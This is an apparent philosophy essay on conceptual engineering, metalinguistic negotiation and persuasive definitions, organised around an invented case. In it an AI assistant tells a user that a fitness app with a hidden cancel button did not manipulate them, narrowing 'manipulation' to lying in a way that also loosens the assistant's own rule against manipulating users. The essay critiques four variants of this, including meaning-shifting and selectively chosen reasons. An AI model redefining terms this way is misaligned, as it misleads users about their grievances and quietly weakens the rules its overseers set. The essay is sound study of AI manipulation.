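# Legitimate Conceptual Revision and Semantic Manipulation by AI Systems

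## What it means to change a concept

A concept is what a person uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept of a lie can tell a lie from an honest mistake, and can infer from "that was a lie" that the speaker knew the statement was false. People revise their concepts all their lives, often in argument. A friend might insist that leaving out a crucial fact is also a lie, and if the friend is persuasive, the person's concept of a lie changes to include omissions. AI systems now take part in such conversations. People ask them whether a manager's remark was harassment or whether a contract is fair, and the answers can change what those people later count as harassment or as fair.

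A change in a concept may be a legitimate revision, meaning one that is acceptable all things considered. It may also be the product of manipulation, which is influence that is objectionable because of how it works on a person. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a clear idea of what changes when a concept changes.

### Belief, meaning and concept

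In 2005 astronomers found Eris, an icy body far beyond Pluto that is slightly smaller across than Pluto but about 25 percent more massive. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) recounts how astronomers then had to decide whether Eris was a planet and, if it was, where the list of planets would end. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming celestial bodies, voted on the question in Prague on 24 August 2006. Under the definition the IAU (2006) announced that day, a planet in our solar system is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it orbits within the Kuiper Belt, a swarm of bodies beyond Neptune. Pluto and Eris both became "dwarf planets", a class separate from planets.

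When people learned that Eris existed, their beliefs changed, but they could still use the word "planet" exactly as before. The IAU's vote changed the word's meaning, at least officially. Its members learned nothing new about Pluto from the vote; they adopted a rule for applying the word, which the IAU described as a rule for its own usage. A person's concept changes when that person begins to sort and infer differently, for instance by grouping Pluto with Eris instead of with Mars, and by expecting any planet to dominate its region of space.

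One of these can change without the others. Alice Zurlo, an astrophysicist, accepts the result of the 2006 vote but told National Geographic that "Pluto will always be a planet to me." An astronomer could also have had the concept of an orbit-clearing body for years before the vote without having a one-word name for it.

It is often hard to tell which change has taken place. A schoolteacher who drops Pluto from the list of planets may have acquired a new concept, or kept the old one and learned what astronomers now say. Many philosophers also speak of a person's "conception" of a thing, roughly the person's views about it. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) warns that many supposed changes of concept might turn out to be changes of something else, depending on how one draws these distinctions. A rough test is to ask what would settle the disagreement.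 Two people who disagree about the mass of Eris can measure it. If two people agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they differ over a concept, the meaning of a word, or both.

The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet continues. In 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*). Supporters point out that Pluto is round and has mountains, glaciers and a thin atmosphere. In *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, Brown (2026) replied that Earth's moon is also round, is 50 percent larger than Pluto, and once had volcanoes that erupted real lava. He argued that anyone who refuses to call the Moon a planet already accepts that orbits matter. Both sides have decent reasons for how they classify Pluto,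 and neither is mistaken about Pluto itself. This is why people can argue rationally about concepts even when no observation would settle the argument.

### Carnap's method and Strawson's complaint

Philosophers call the deliberate version of this activity conceptual engineering. It means assessing concepts or word meanings and trying to improve them, rather than only describing them. According to Burgess and colleagues, the work includes finding defects, proposing remedies, and trying to put the remedies into practice. A concept might be defective because it is incoherent, because it holds back a science, or because using it does moral or political harm. The engineer can then accept the defect, repair the concept, replace it or drop it. David Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, adds that conceptual engineers should also design concepts from scratch, just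 as engineers build new bridges as well as mending old ones. A good proposal does not guarantee uptake, meaning that people actually come to use the proposed concept or wording. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting a community to adopt an engineered concept the implementation problem. Argument has continued for twenty years since the Prague vote, which suggests that even an official vote does not solve this problem.

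The best-known precursor is Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more precise one for some theoretical purpose. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four requirements for the new concept. It must be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases. It must be more precise, with explicit rules of use. It must be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps people state general laws or theorems. And it should be simple. Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", in the sense of how things feel, with temperature. The two concepts are similar enough because in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, it also has the higher temperature. Thermometers make the new concept precise, and it is fruitful because it can be used to state the ideal gas law, while "warmer" cannot.

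Pinder also treats "planet" as an explication, and it does reasonably well as one. Eight of the nine familiar planets kept their status. The rules are more explicit than before, though not perfectly so. The planetary scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu objected in National Geographic that not even Earth or Jupiter has cleared its orbit.

The four requirements can conflict, and Carnap does not say how to weigh them. Pinder draws on the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who argues that the weights depend on the aim. Someone who wants a tool for science will give up similarity to gain fruitfulness, while someone who wants to understand the old concept will do the reverse. So calling a concept "better" is incomplete without saying what the concept is for, and people who share a language may have different purposes.

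P. F. Strawson attacked the whole method in 1963, at least as a way of solving philosophical problems. He wrote that offering a scientific definition to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. It serves only to "change the subject". Pinder finds a fuller argument here than the quick dismissal readers often see. People use everyday concepts in law courts and kitchens, and in judging one another's characters, and those uses generate puzzles. If the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, is it really either? A lesson on temperature doesn't answer that question, because the question arose from the concept of warmth. For Strawson, solving the puzzle would mean showing which step in the reasoning was wrong and why it had looked right, and a new concept does neither by itself.

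Philosophers have answered Strawson in several ways. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, defend a context-sensitive account of what it takes to stay on the same topic. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, argues that word meanings alone cannot explain sameness of topic and that the explanation must include concepts. But *The Old Problem Problem* argues that Strawson's objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment after more than sixty years.

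How much a change of subject matters depends on why someone asked the question. Someone who wanted to know whether Eris was the tenth planet loses little if astronomers have replaced that question with a clearer one. But if someone wants to know whether a business partner cheated them, and we answer using a tidy new definition of cheating, they might get a precise answer to a question they never asked.

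### Why other people's usage matters

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word means depends on the speaker's community and surroundings as well as the speaker's mind. This complicates the account so far, which made it seem that a person could change a concept alone.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the concepts a person has depend partly on how their community uses words. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and holds many true beliefs about it. One day the patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then asks readers to imagine the same man, with exactly the same body, sensations and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various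 other rheumatoid ailments. There he says the same words without making the same mistake. Burge concludes that in that community the man is thinking about some broader condition rather than arthritis, even though the two stories differ only in how other people use the word.

Putnam had reached a similar conclusion in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. His example of water clarifies the difference between belief and meaning. In 1750 nobody knew that water was H2O; a century later chemists did. On Putnam's account, the meaning of "water" stayed the same even though beliefs about water changed enormously. In Prague, by contrast, the rule changed although the facts had not.

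The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* records, among other objections to these arguments, Tim Crane's reply that Burge's patient has exactly the same dispositions in both stories and therefore the same concept, one that was always broader than his doctor's. If Crane is right, a person's concept depends less on other people's usage than Burge allows. But the patient still needs to talk to doctors, so he has to adopt their usage or persuade them to change it.

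If externalism is even partly right, nobody can change the meaning of a public word by privately deciding to. It also follows that anyone who changes how a whole community uses a word, or becomes the expert others defer to, can change what people mean by it without speaking to each of them and, as with Burge's patient, without their noticing.

### When the concept is itself a standard

The new definition of "planet" was easy to assess in one respect, because astronomers could ask whether it was clear and useful without relying on the concept of a planet. It is harder to assess a new definition of a value concept, such as fairness, harm or manipulation, without relying on the concept itself. If someone proposes a new concept of fairness, people will want to know whether adopting it would be fair, and the answer may be no by the old concept and yes by the new one. The central difficulty about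 legitimate revision is that revising a value concept also changes the standard by which people judge the revision.

The philosopher Matti Eklund (2026) raises an extreme version of this problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. He imagines a concept, "ought\*", that resembles "ought" but differs from it. A person might know that they ought to do one thing and ought\* to do another. Which should they do? In a review of Eklund's work, Nicholas Drake describes a character called Bad Guy, who agrees when told that he ought not to behave as he does, but adds that he ought\* to. Asking which of the two concepts one ought to use does not help, because the question already uses one of them. Burgess and colleagues allow that some circularity may be unavoidable with concepts this basic.

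Everyday value concepts leave more room. To assess a new concept of fairness, people can rely on other things they care about, such as honesty or the relief of suffering, and hold those fixed while they do so. This works as long as those related concepts stay fixed. Someone who is revising several of them at once, over a long series of conversations with the same adviser, has less to rely on.

### The hidden cancel button

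In an invented case, an AI assistant's developer has given it a rule not to manipulate users. A user started a free trial of a fitness app, tried to cancel but could not find the button, and paid for four months. The button was in pale grey type at the bottom of a page inside the privacy settings. The user asks the assistant whether the app manipulated them. The assistant says no, because the app contained no lies. The terms accurately stated the price, the renewal date and how to cancel.

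The answer "Manipulation requires a lie" does well on two of Carnap's tests, simplicity and precision. It does badly on similarity, since many people would call a deliberately buried button manipulative. Strawson would also object, because the user wanted to know whether the company had treated them wrongly and learned instead that it had made no false statements.

If the user accepts the narrower meaning, their beliefs about the app, such as where the button is, need not change, but they now draw different inferences from them. Before, they inferred that they had a grievance, grounds for demanding a refund, and a reason to warn other people. Now they infer that they were careless. They may also stop recognising the next buried button as the same sort of trick. The app's makers escape the accusation without changing the design. They may still hear that the design is inconvenient, but a company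 can tolerate that criticism.

If only lies count as manipulation, the assistant's own rule, "do not manipulate users", forbids less even though its wording hasn't changed. An assistant that hides an option, or exploits a user's haste or loneliness, would comply as long as everything it says is true. The assistant therefore has something to gain from the narrower meaning, whether or not it aims to. The central difficulty also returns here, because the user might wonder whether the assistant has just manipulated them. That is a serious question under the wider concept, but under the narrower one a sincere answer cannot be manipulation, and a user who has adopted that concept no longer has the word they need to make the complaint.

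A single conversation does not change English. On Burge's view, this user is like the patient with the aching thigh, in that they have picked up a false belief about manipulation that the next person they talk to can correct. But if the assistant gives millions of people the same answer, and they start using the word that way among themselves, there may be no one left to correct them, and the answer would then be true because the word's meaning would have changed.

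Several views compete over what would make the assistant's answer legitimate. According to one, the answer is legitimate if it moved the user by reasons they could weigh, and illegitimate if it bypassed their rational agency by influencing them in some other way. Those who put self-direction first look for reflective endorsement, meaning that the user approves of the change after considering both the change and how it came about. Others judge the change by whether the new concept is better than the old one, as Sally Haslanger does in proposing a revised concept of "woman". Defenders of epistemic paternalism hold that one may sometimes correct a person's thinking without consulting them, for that person's own epistemic good. People who worry about power object to any single speaker having so much influence over a shared language, however good its definitions are. Some hold that an AI system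 should stay neutral wherever the values behind a word are in dispute.

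## Open and hidden disputes about the meaning of words

The astronomers in Prague knew that they were voting on a definition, but most people who argue over the meaning of a word never mention definitions. One person applies the word to a case, another refuses to, and they seem to disagree only about the case. The philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation: a dispute about how people should use a word, which they conduct by using the word rather than discussing it. When the assistant told its user that the fitness app had not manipulated them, it may have been taking a side in such a dispute without the user knowing there was one.

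### Arguing about torture by using the word

Plunkett and Sundell set out the idea in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013). In one of their examples, two people in a policy debate disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. The speaker who says it is torture follows the United Nations, which counts as torture any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function.

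If each speaker uses "torture" according to their own definition, both may be telling the truth, and what they literally say does not conflict. But people also convey things by their choice of words. In a debate about how to treat prisoners, someone who calls waterboarding torture conveys that this is a good way to use the word in that debate, while someone who declines to call it that conveys the opposite. Those views do conflict, and the speakers are arguing about them.

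Only some disputes about words are negotiations. In *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement*, Podosky imagines two people at a bar. One says that a drink with vodka in it is not a martini, and the other replies that almost all bars make martinis with vodka. If they only want to know how people use "martini", they can ask around. The dispute becomes a negotiation if they agree about what bars do but still argue about what the word ought to mean.

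The two speakers in the torture debate can't resolve their dispute by using two different words. US policy bans "torture" by name, so whoever settles what the word means also settles what interrogators may do. Some reasons for or against a definition are better than others. For example, a definition might fit earlier court decisions, or it might leave out the cruelty that the ban exists to prevent. People who exchange such reasons can be as reasonable as people who argue about facts. Some philosophers had inferred that if two speakers really disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference because people can also disagree about which meaning to use.

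*Negotiating “Women”* points out another merit of this account, which is that one speaker may be making a moral mistake in choosing a concept even if neither speaker is confused about their own. Semantic externalism complicates the account but does not defeat it. If the community fixes what "torture" means, one of the two speakers is saying something false, but both may still be conveying views about how people should use the word.

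The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that an English speaker and a German speaker can disagree about the same matter, but on Plunkett and Sundell's account each seems to be making a proposal about a word in their own language. A natural response is that the speakers disagree about which acts a ban should group together, and people can discuss that in any language. Another difficulty is that many speakers would deny that they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell accept this, and reply that people are often wrong about what they are doing in an argument. That reply would not be enough by itself, but the rough test from the Pluto dispute gives it some support, since two people can agree on every fact about waterboarding and still disagree about whether it is torture.

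*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) describes four ways in which these negotiations vary. The first is motive. Two people opening a restaurant want to agree on whether their chili is "spicy" so that they can write the menu, while two people on sports radio, arguing over whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great "athlete", may have no hope of agreeing. The second is audience, as the restaurant owners are talking to each other and the radio speakers mostly to the listeners. Negotiations also vary in scope. A couple and their estate agent may settle what "walkable" means for one house hunt, while a political theorist may want everybody to use "democracy" in a new way. Finally, speakers may apply different kinds of standard. If one asks which use of a word is morally best and the other asks which use best promotes knowledge, they may not disagree after all.

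An AI assistant's answer is hard to place on this map. To the user, it looks like the private talk about the chili, and its scope seems limited to one fitness app. But the assistant may be giving the same answer to a great many people, as a radio broadcast would, though none of them can see the others' conversations.

### Speakers who don't want the best answer

So far the two speakers in the torture debate have looked like colleagues with rival proposals. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields (2021) argues that philosophers imagine the speakers this way because they model them on themselves. Shields uses the term "Inquiry Assumption" for the idea that people who argue for a view of a concept want to find the correct or best view of it.

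The history of the second speaker's definition makes this doubtful. The definition comes from an August 2002 memo by Jay Bybee, then an Assistant Attorney General in the Bush administration. The law professor David Luban told Congress in 2009 that the administration's interrogation memos read as if their authors had worked backwards from the conclusion they wanted. Bybee's memo did not cite *United States v. Lee*, in which a court upheld the convictions of law officers who had waterboarded prisoners to get confessions. Luban said any lawyer could have found the case in seconds by searching for "water torture".

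If Luban is right, the memo is an example of what Shields calls conceptual domination. People do this when they use institutions and their authority to get a view of a concept widely adopted and enforced, because it serves interests of theirs that are irrelevant to inquiry or hinder it. Shields's other main example is a bill proposed in the US Congress in 2017, which lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies helped draft. These companies pay their sellers for recruiting other sellers as well as for sales. Courts have treated a lack of buyers outside the network as a sign of a pyramid scheme. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as one that pays people for recruitment rather than mainly for sales to "ultimate users", which sounds strict. But it also counted the sellers as ultimate users, so a company could sell only to its own recruits and still escape the label.

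Shields suggests looking for bad reasoning about the concept, the use of authority to settle the question, an unwillingness to answer qualified critics, and silence about one's own interests. None of these signs is proof. Bybee said the memo gave honest advice in good faith, and he may have believed it, but people misjudge their own motives. A competent dominator will also imitate an inquirer, like a manager who holds regular meetings to hear the staff and then ignores what they say.

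Plunkett and Sundell reply that they never assumed good faith, which would make what Shields describes one more variety of metalinguistic negotiation. Their list of possible motives includes intimidating an opponent and advancing a view while avoiding accountability for it. Davies, in *Identity Display*, adds that people sometimes argue over words to show which group they belong to.

This seems right as a defence of their theory, since nothing in the torture example requires the second speaker to be sincere. But if insincere speakers negotiate too, then calling a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation shows only that the disagreement is real. Whether it is also reasonable depends on whether the speakers would change their use of the word if given good reasons. Shields concludes from this that arguing with dominators may only help them look like inquirers, and that exposing their interests may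 work better unless there is an undecided audience to persuade.

Shields's definition depends on what people aim to do, which makes it awkward to apply to an AI system. An assistant might define "manipulate" narrowly without aiming to get anyone to adopt that meaning. Perhaps the company that trained it has that aim, or perhaps nobody does.

### How some meanings stay in place

A speaker can win a dispute about a word without having the better argument. In another of Podosky's examples, a sous-chef tells the head chef that cows aren't food because they are persons. The head chef answers, "In this restaurant, cows are food!" and the sous-chef says, "Yes, chef." Both can contribute to the dispute, but the head chef's contributions have far more effect. Hansen's *Metalinguistic Proposals* draws a related distinction between proposing a use of a word, which anyone can do, and requiring it, which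 takes authority. A journal editor, for example, can require authors to write "they" instead of "he".

Podosky accepts some such inequalities. An experienced doctor should usually have more say than an intern over what a medical term means. Podosky calls it metalinguistic injustice when prejudice about who the speakers are gives one of them more control, for example when a man's view of what "sexual harassment" means prevails because he is a man.

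Podosky (2021), in *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, argues that influences outside a conversation also help keep established meanings in place. People in a community pick up similar stereotypes and copy the way others already classify things. Someone who argues for a new meaning one conversation at a time works against both habits. Those with political influence can also reinforce an old meaning by law, without having to persuade anyone that it is correct. In 2019 the Nationals, a conservative party in Australia, set out to lobby for a ban on calling oat, soy and almond drinks "milk", after a bad year for dairy farmers.

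An assistant can't sack anyone, so its influence is more like the doctor's than the head chef's. People defer to it because they assume it knows what words mean. That is sensible for "arthritis" but less sensible for "manipulation", because philosophers have rival accounts of manipulation and no profession has the final say.

Speakers can also change a word's meaning by pretending that nothing has changed. Kazankov and Yi (2024), in *Linguistic imposters*, describe people who misunderstand a word and consistently misuse it while believing that they are using it correctly. Their suggested examples include "blockchain" and "OCD", but their main ones come from American politics. "Critical race theory" names an academic theory about structural racism and power. According to Kazankov and Yi, many people now apply the term to any teaching about race in schools and workplaces. In 2021, the activist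 Christopher Rufo wrote openly of a plan to "recodify" it to cover a range of unpopular cultural ideas. Rufo knew the older meaning, but Kazankov and Yi argue that many of the people who picked up the new usage thought it was the original one.

They contrast this with changes that people can see happening. The philosopher Kate Manne argued in print for widening "misogyny" to cover social practices as well as hateful attitudes. The makers of oat milk didn't argue for widening "milk", but most shoppers can tell that the carton doesn't contain milk in the old sense. In both cases people can ask whether they want the new usage, a question that doesn't come up when they mistake it for the old one.

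### Four ways to answer the user

The case of the hidden cancel button can take four forms, which differ in how the assistant introduces the narrow meaning of "manipulate".

Suppose the assistant argues for its meaning by saying, "People use 'manipulate' in different ways. I'd keep it for cases where someone lies to you, because companies need a rule they can follow. By that standard the app didn't manipulate you." The user can see that the word has more than one meaning, which one the assistant prefers, and why. Even if they don't know whether the assistant or its developer has something to gain from that meaning, they can reply that "make cancelling as easy as signing up" is also a rule companies can follow, so the assistant's reason doesn't favour the narrow meaning.

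Now suppose the assistant says, "No. Manipulation means getting someone to do something by lying to them, and the app's terms were accurate." The user can see this definition and test it. For example, a man who sulks until his sister lends him money has told no lies, but most people would say he manipulated her. The user can't see, however, that the assistant chose this definition. The sentence sounds like the doctor's remark about arthritis, and a user who hears it that way will accept it as a correction instead of weighing it as a proposal. This is close to what Kazankov and Yi describe but may not fully fit, because they count a usage as a misuse only where the correct use is fairly settled, usually because experts agree and other people defer to them. The exact boundaries of "manipulation" are not settled in that way, so the assistant is wrong to present them as if they were.

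The assistant might also use the narrow meaning without stating it: "I checked the terms and the emails and found nothing false, so you weren't manipulated. Next time, look through the settings before the trial ends." The word "so" depends on an unstated definition, because the conclusion follows only if manipulation requires a falsehood. A user who asks why it follows can expose that assumption, but a user who is embarrassed about the money may not ask. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph, 2023) treats commitments about how to use words as part of a conversation's common ground, meaning what the speakers take for granted. If the user replies "I suppose I was careless", the narrow meaning has plausibly become part of the common ground, and later answers can build on it.

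The last assistant switches between two meanings of "manipulate". It says that the app did not manipulate the user, since everything in the terms was true. When the user asks about a refund, it replies, "I wouldn't bother. Nobody manipulated you, so paying was your own free choice." The user then brings up the grey button, and the assistant explains that it only meant the app hadn't lied. Its first and last remarks use the narrow meaning, but its advice about the refund depends on the wide one. The absence of lies does not show that the choice was free, because an app can interfere with a choice without lying.

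LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a similar practice they call "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word for its ordinary associations, then retreats to a narrow technical sense when someone objects. Their examples are words the AI industry uses about its products, such as "hallucination" and "reasoning". They add that speakers can do this without intending to deceive, so the user need not settle what the assistant intended. But to contest the shift in meaning, the user has to compare remarks from different points in the conversation, each of which sounds fine alone.

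### Is hiddenness the fault?

These answers don't necessarily get worse as the assistant hides more. If not announcing a proposal counts as hiding it, ordinary speakers hide their proposals all the time. Hansen describes experiments by the psychologists Brennan and Clark in which two people on either side of a barrier had to put matching picture cards in the same order. One called a shoe a "docksider", the other asked "a what?", and after some discussion they settled on "pennyloafer" and kept to it. Neither said that they were proposing a term, and if that were a fault, almost every conversation would have it.

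It mattered little what the pair called the shoe, but people also make silent proposals when a great deal is at stake. When a Boston physician stood trial in 1975 over an abortion, the prosecutor said "baby" throughout and the defence lawyer said "fetus". Neither had to announce a proposal, because anyone in the courtroom could hear the two sides using different words, whereas the user with the fitness app hears only one side.

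So failing to announce a proposal is not by itself the fault. The assistant that states the narrow meaning as fact misreports how people use the word, even if its definition is a good one. The assistant that shifts between meanings reasons badly, and announcing both meanings at the start would not fix its inference about free choice. The assistant that uses the narrow meaning without comment is the hardest case, because people do the same every day. If something is wrong with its answer, it is that the user loses a grievance through a step they had little chance of noticing.

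There are several reasons to hold an AI system to a stricter rule than a friend. A friend who uses "manipulate" narrowly will meet other people who don't, and may adopt their usage, whereas an assistant may give the next user the same answer. People also use an assistant partly as a dictionary, so they are likely to take its proposals about what a word should mean as reports of what it does mean. Finally, an assistant can easily add a sentence explaining what it means by a word, while a friend who did this would be tiresome.

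An assistant that constantly flagged disputable words would be tiresome, because almost every useful adjective has a threshold that somebody could dispute. A person who asks for a walkable neighbourhood and a restaurant that isn't too spicy doesn't want two paragraphs on "walkable" and "spicy", and readers who see a warning in every answer will learn to skip them all. Flags can also do harm. Someone who describes months of abuse at work and is first told that "harassment" is a contested term may conclude that their complaint is weak. Plunkett and Sundell also think that people often negotiate over words without realising it, and a rule requiring an assistant to announce its proposals about meaning is little use if the assistant can't tell when it is making one.

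A narrower rule avoids most of this. The assistant could mention the meaning of a word only when another common meaning would change the answer and the answer matters to the user. In the fitness app case, it could add one sentence, "If you mean that they lied to you, no, but if hiding the way out counts, then yes." It would not need to discuss meaning in the chili case. The rule still relies on the assistant to judge which meanings are common and what matters to the user, and an assistant that already takes manipulation to mean lying may not notice that another meaning would change the answer.

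## Legitimacy as persuasion through reasons

The assistant that argued openly for its meaning of "manipulate" seems the least troubling of the four that told the user the fitness app had not manipulated them. The user could see its reason and answer it. On one view, legitimacy requires only that a revision work through the person's own assessment of the reasons for and against it.

There are good reasons to hold this view. Suppose an employer puts a drug in the office coffee that gives everyone a better concept of harassment overnight. Most people would object, even if they later agreed that the new concept was better. One explanation is that the drug would have worked just as well with a worse concept, whereas a careful listener's acceptance of an argument depends partly on whether the argument is good. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as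 "causal levers", so that a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. A listener who weighs reasons has some protection against such manipulation.

The view also avoids much of the difficulty about revising value concepts. Two people who can't agree on which concept of fairness is better may still agree that each should try to convince the other by argument. The same standard applies to a friend, a textbook and an AI system. It can also allow some appeals to feelings. Someone who asks "How would you feel if they did that to you?" is also pointing to a reason.

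### Three accounts of manipulation

If reasons make a revision legitimate, we might expect manipulation to be influence that avoids or corrupts reasons. Philosophers have found it hard to define this kind of influence precisely. Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses rational agency, the person's capacity to weigh reasons. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it, where a message flashes by too fast to notice and makes the viewer want a Coke. It doesn't fit nagging, which can be manipulative without bypassing that capacity. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent may think about the request constantly. Widening the account to cover any non-rational influence would make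 it too broad. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, hardly seems manipulative, even though a single good suit is poor evidence of what the applicant is like from day to day.

Others say that manipulation is trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or a habit of attending to the wrong things. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into groundless jealousy. But nagging is a problem for this view too, since the worn-down parent need not be mistaken about the phone or the teenager.

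On the third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging now fits well, and so does a friend's threat to sulk unless he gets his way. Iago no longer fits, because he can deceive Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this limit and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Recent work tries to bring these forms together. Noggle now argues that all manipulation induces mistakes, and that someone who gives in to pressure against their better judgment has made one. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond well to their reasons, using their capacity to reason rather than bypassing it. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work, and thinks cases count as manipulation according to how closely they resemble the clearest examples. Renzo's account suits the reasons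 view best, though it leaves open which reasons matter, since a person's moral reasons and self-interest can conflict.

None of these accounts supports the assistant's claim that manipulation requires a lie. The app's designers put the cancel button where users would not notice it, drew their attention away from an option that mattered, and made leaving tiresome. The design plausibly counts as manipulation on the first two accounts and, at a stretch, on the third.

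### Can an unnoticed influence give reasons?

The bypassing account seems to condemn nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. For example, an employer might enroll staff in a pension unless they opt out. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges like this usually give people reasons. People tend to take a default as a recommendation, and following a recommendation is sensible when you know little about the matter.

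Levy discusses an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists. When the specialists had to decide whether to order a CT scan, 54 percent did. When they learned that someone had already ordered the scan, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers thought this irrational, because only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. On his account, a bad default subverts people's autonomy as a lie does, by giving them something false or irrelevant to reason from.

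Levy writes about choices rather than concepts, but his argument also applies to the assistant that used "manipulate" in a narrow sense without saying so. The assistant's usage is an implicit recommendation about how to use the word, and a user who adopts it may be responding to a reason, as Burge's patient was when he trusted his doctor about "arthritis".

This is awkward for the reasons view, because almost any influence might now count as giving a reason. One response is to accept only reasons the person can notice, since people can't object to a recommendation they don't know they have received. Another is to require that the reason be good enough, since an assistant's use of "manipulation" is weaker evidence of what the word means than a doctor's use of "arthritis". The reasons view probably needs both requirements. People can't assess a reason they can't notice, and if the quality of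 the reason didn't matter, a revision could be legitimate because someone trusted a source that did not deserve it.

### Persuasive definitions

Even an open argument for a new meaning can mislead. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which change a word's descriptive meaning but keep its emotional force. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts his example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and misses literary references. The other replies that he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and therefore more deeply cultured than many educated people.

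The second speaker has changed what "culture" describes, but the word is still a term of praise. If the first speaker accepts the new definition, he will start to admire their friend as he used to admire well-read people. Leslie Allan explains that Stevenson saw such definitions as attempts to make a speaker's moral convictions true by definition. Stevenson added that people can do this without realising it.

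The second speaker might have excellent reasons for valuing imagination over reading. But suppose the town library wants a cultured person to choose its books. The job calls for someone who has read a great deal, so the reasons for admiring the friend's imagination are not reasons for giving it to him. If the library chooses him because he is "cultured", it is relying on the word to reach a conclusion that the speaker's reasons don't support.

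The assistant's open argument has the same flaw. It said that companies need a rule they can follow, which might be a decent reason for a regulator to punish only lies, but doesn't show that the user has no grievance. "The app didn't manipulate you" sounds like an acquittal because, in the wider sense of "manipulate", it rules out many ways an app can wrong someone, but the assistant has checked only for lies.

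One can test a persuasive definition by removing the redefined word and checking whether the conclusion still follows. "The app told you no lies, so you have nothing to complain about" has the word removed and is plainly a bad argument, so it fails the test. Kate Manne's wider definition of "misogyny" passes. It extends the word's condemnation to social practices, but one can argue without using the word that those practices harm women and deserve condemnation. A persuasive definition misleads when the reasons offered for it support the new description but not the praise or blame that comes with the word.

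### When a new concept changes the reasons

A deeper objection to the reasons view is that concepts help determine what counts as a reason. The hidden button is a reason to say that the app manipulated the user only until the user accepts the narrow meaning of "manipulate". The reasons view therefore has to specify whether legitimacy depends on how the user assesses the reasons with the old concept or with the new one. If it depends on the old concept, people could never legitimately adopt a concept whose merits they can see only once they have it. If it depends on the new one, adopting a bad concept could count as legitimate just because the user judges the reasons by that concept.

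As with value concepts generally, we can partly judge a new idea by holding related ideas, such as honesty, fixed. This helps less if the related ideas are changing too.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas suggests another answer. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, explains that for Habermas, the terms in which people understand their own interests must be open to criticism by others. People interpret what they want in light of values they share with a community, so they can't properly revise those values alone. Monti adds Charles Taylor's related idea that people judge their own desires as admirable or contemptible in a vocabulary they get from their community.

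In the app case, the user's sister might say, "But they hid the button from you!" She is relying on the concept the user has just given up, and the user can still understand her and reconsider. Her objection lets the user judge the new concept by a standard other than its own, though it doesn't prove that the old concept was better. This helps only if the user talks to someone other than the assistant.

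### Sound reasons, selectively chosen

A speaker can also mislead without giving a bad reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. An assistant could do the same with a definition. It might say, correctly, that a narrow meaning of "manipulate" is easy to apply, protects honest companies from vague accusations and makes disputes quicker to settle. If it leaves out that almost no hidden button counts as manipulation under that meaning, the user may weigh everything they have heard well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

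Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a similar worry about nudges. People can reason well when someone nudges them, which is what lets a designer rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. Good reasoning by the listener is therefore not enough to make persuasion legitimate.

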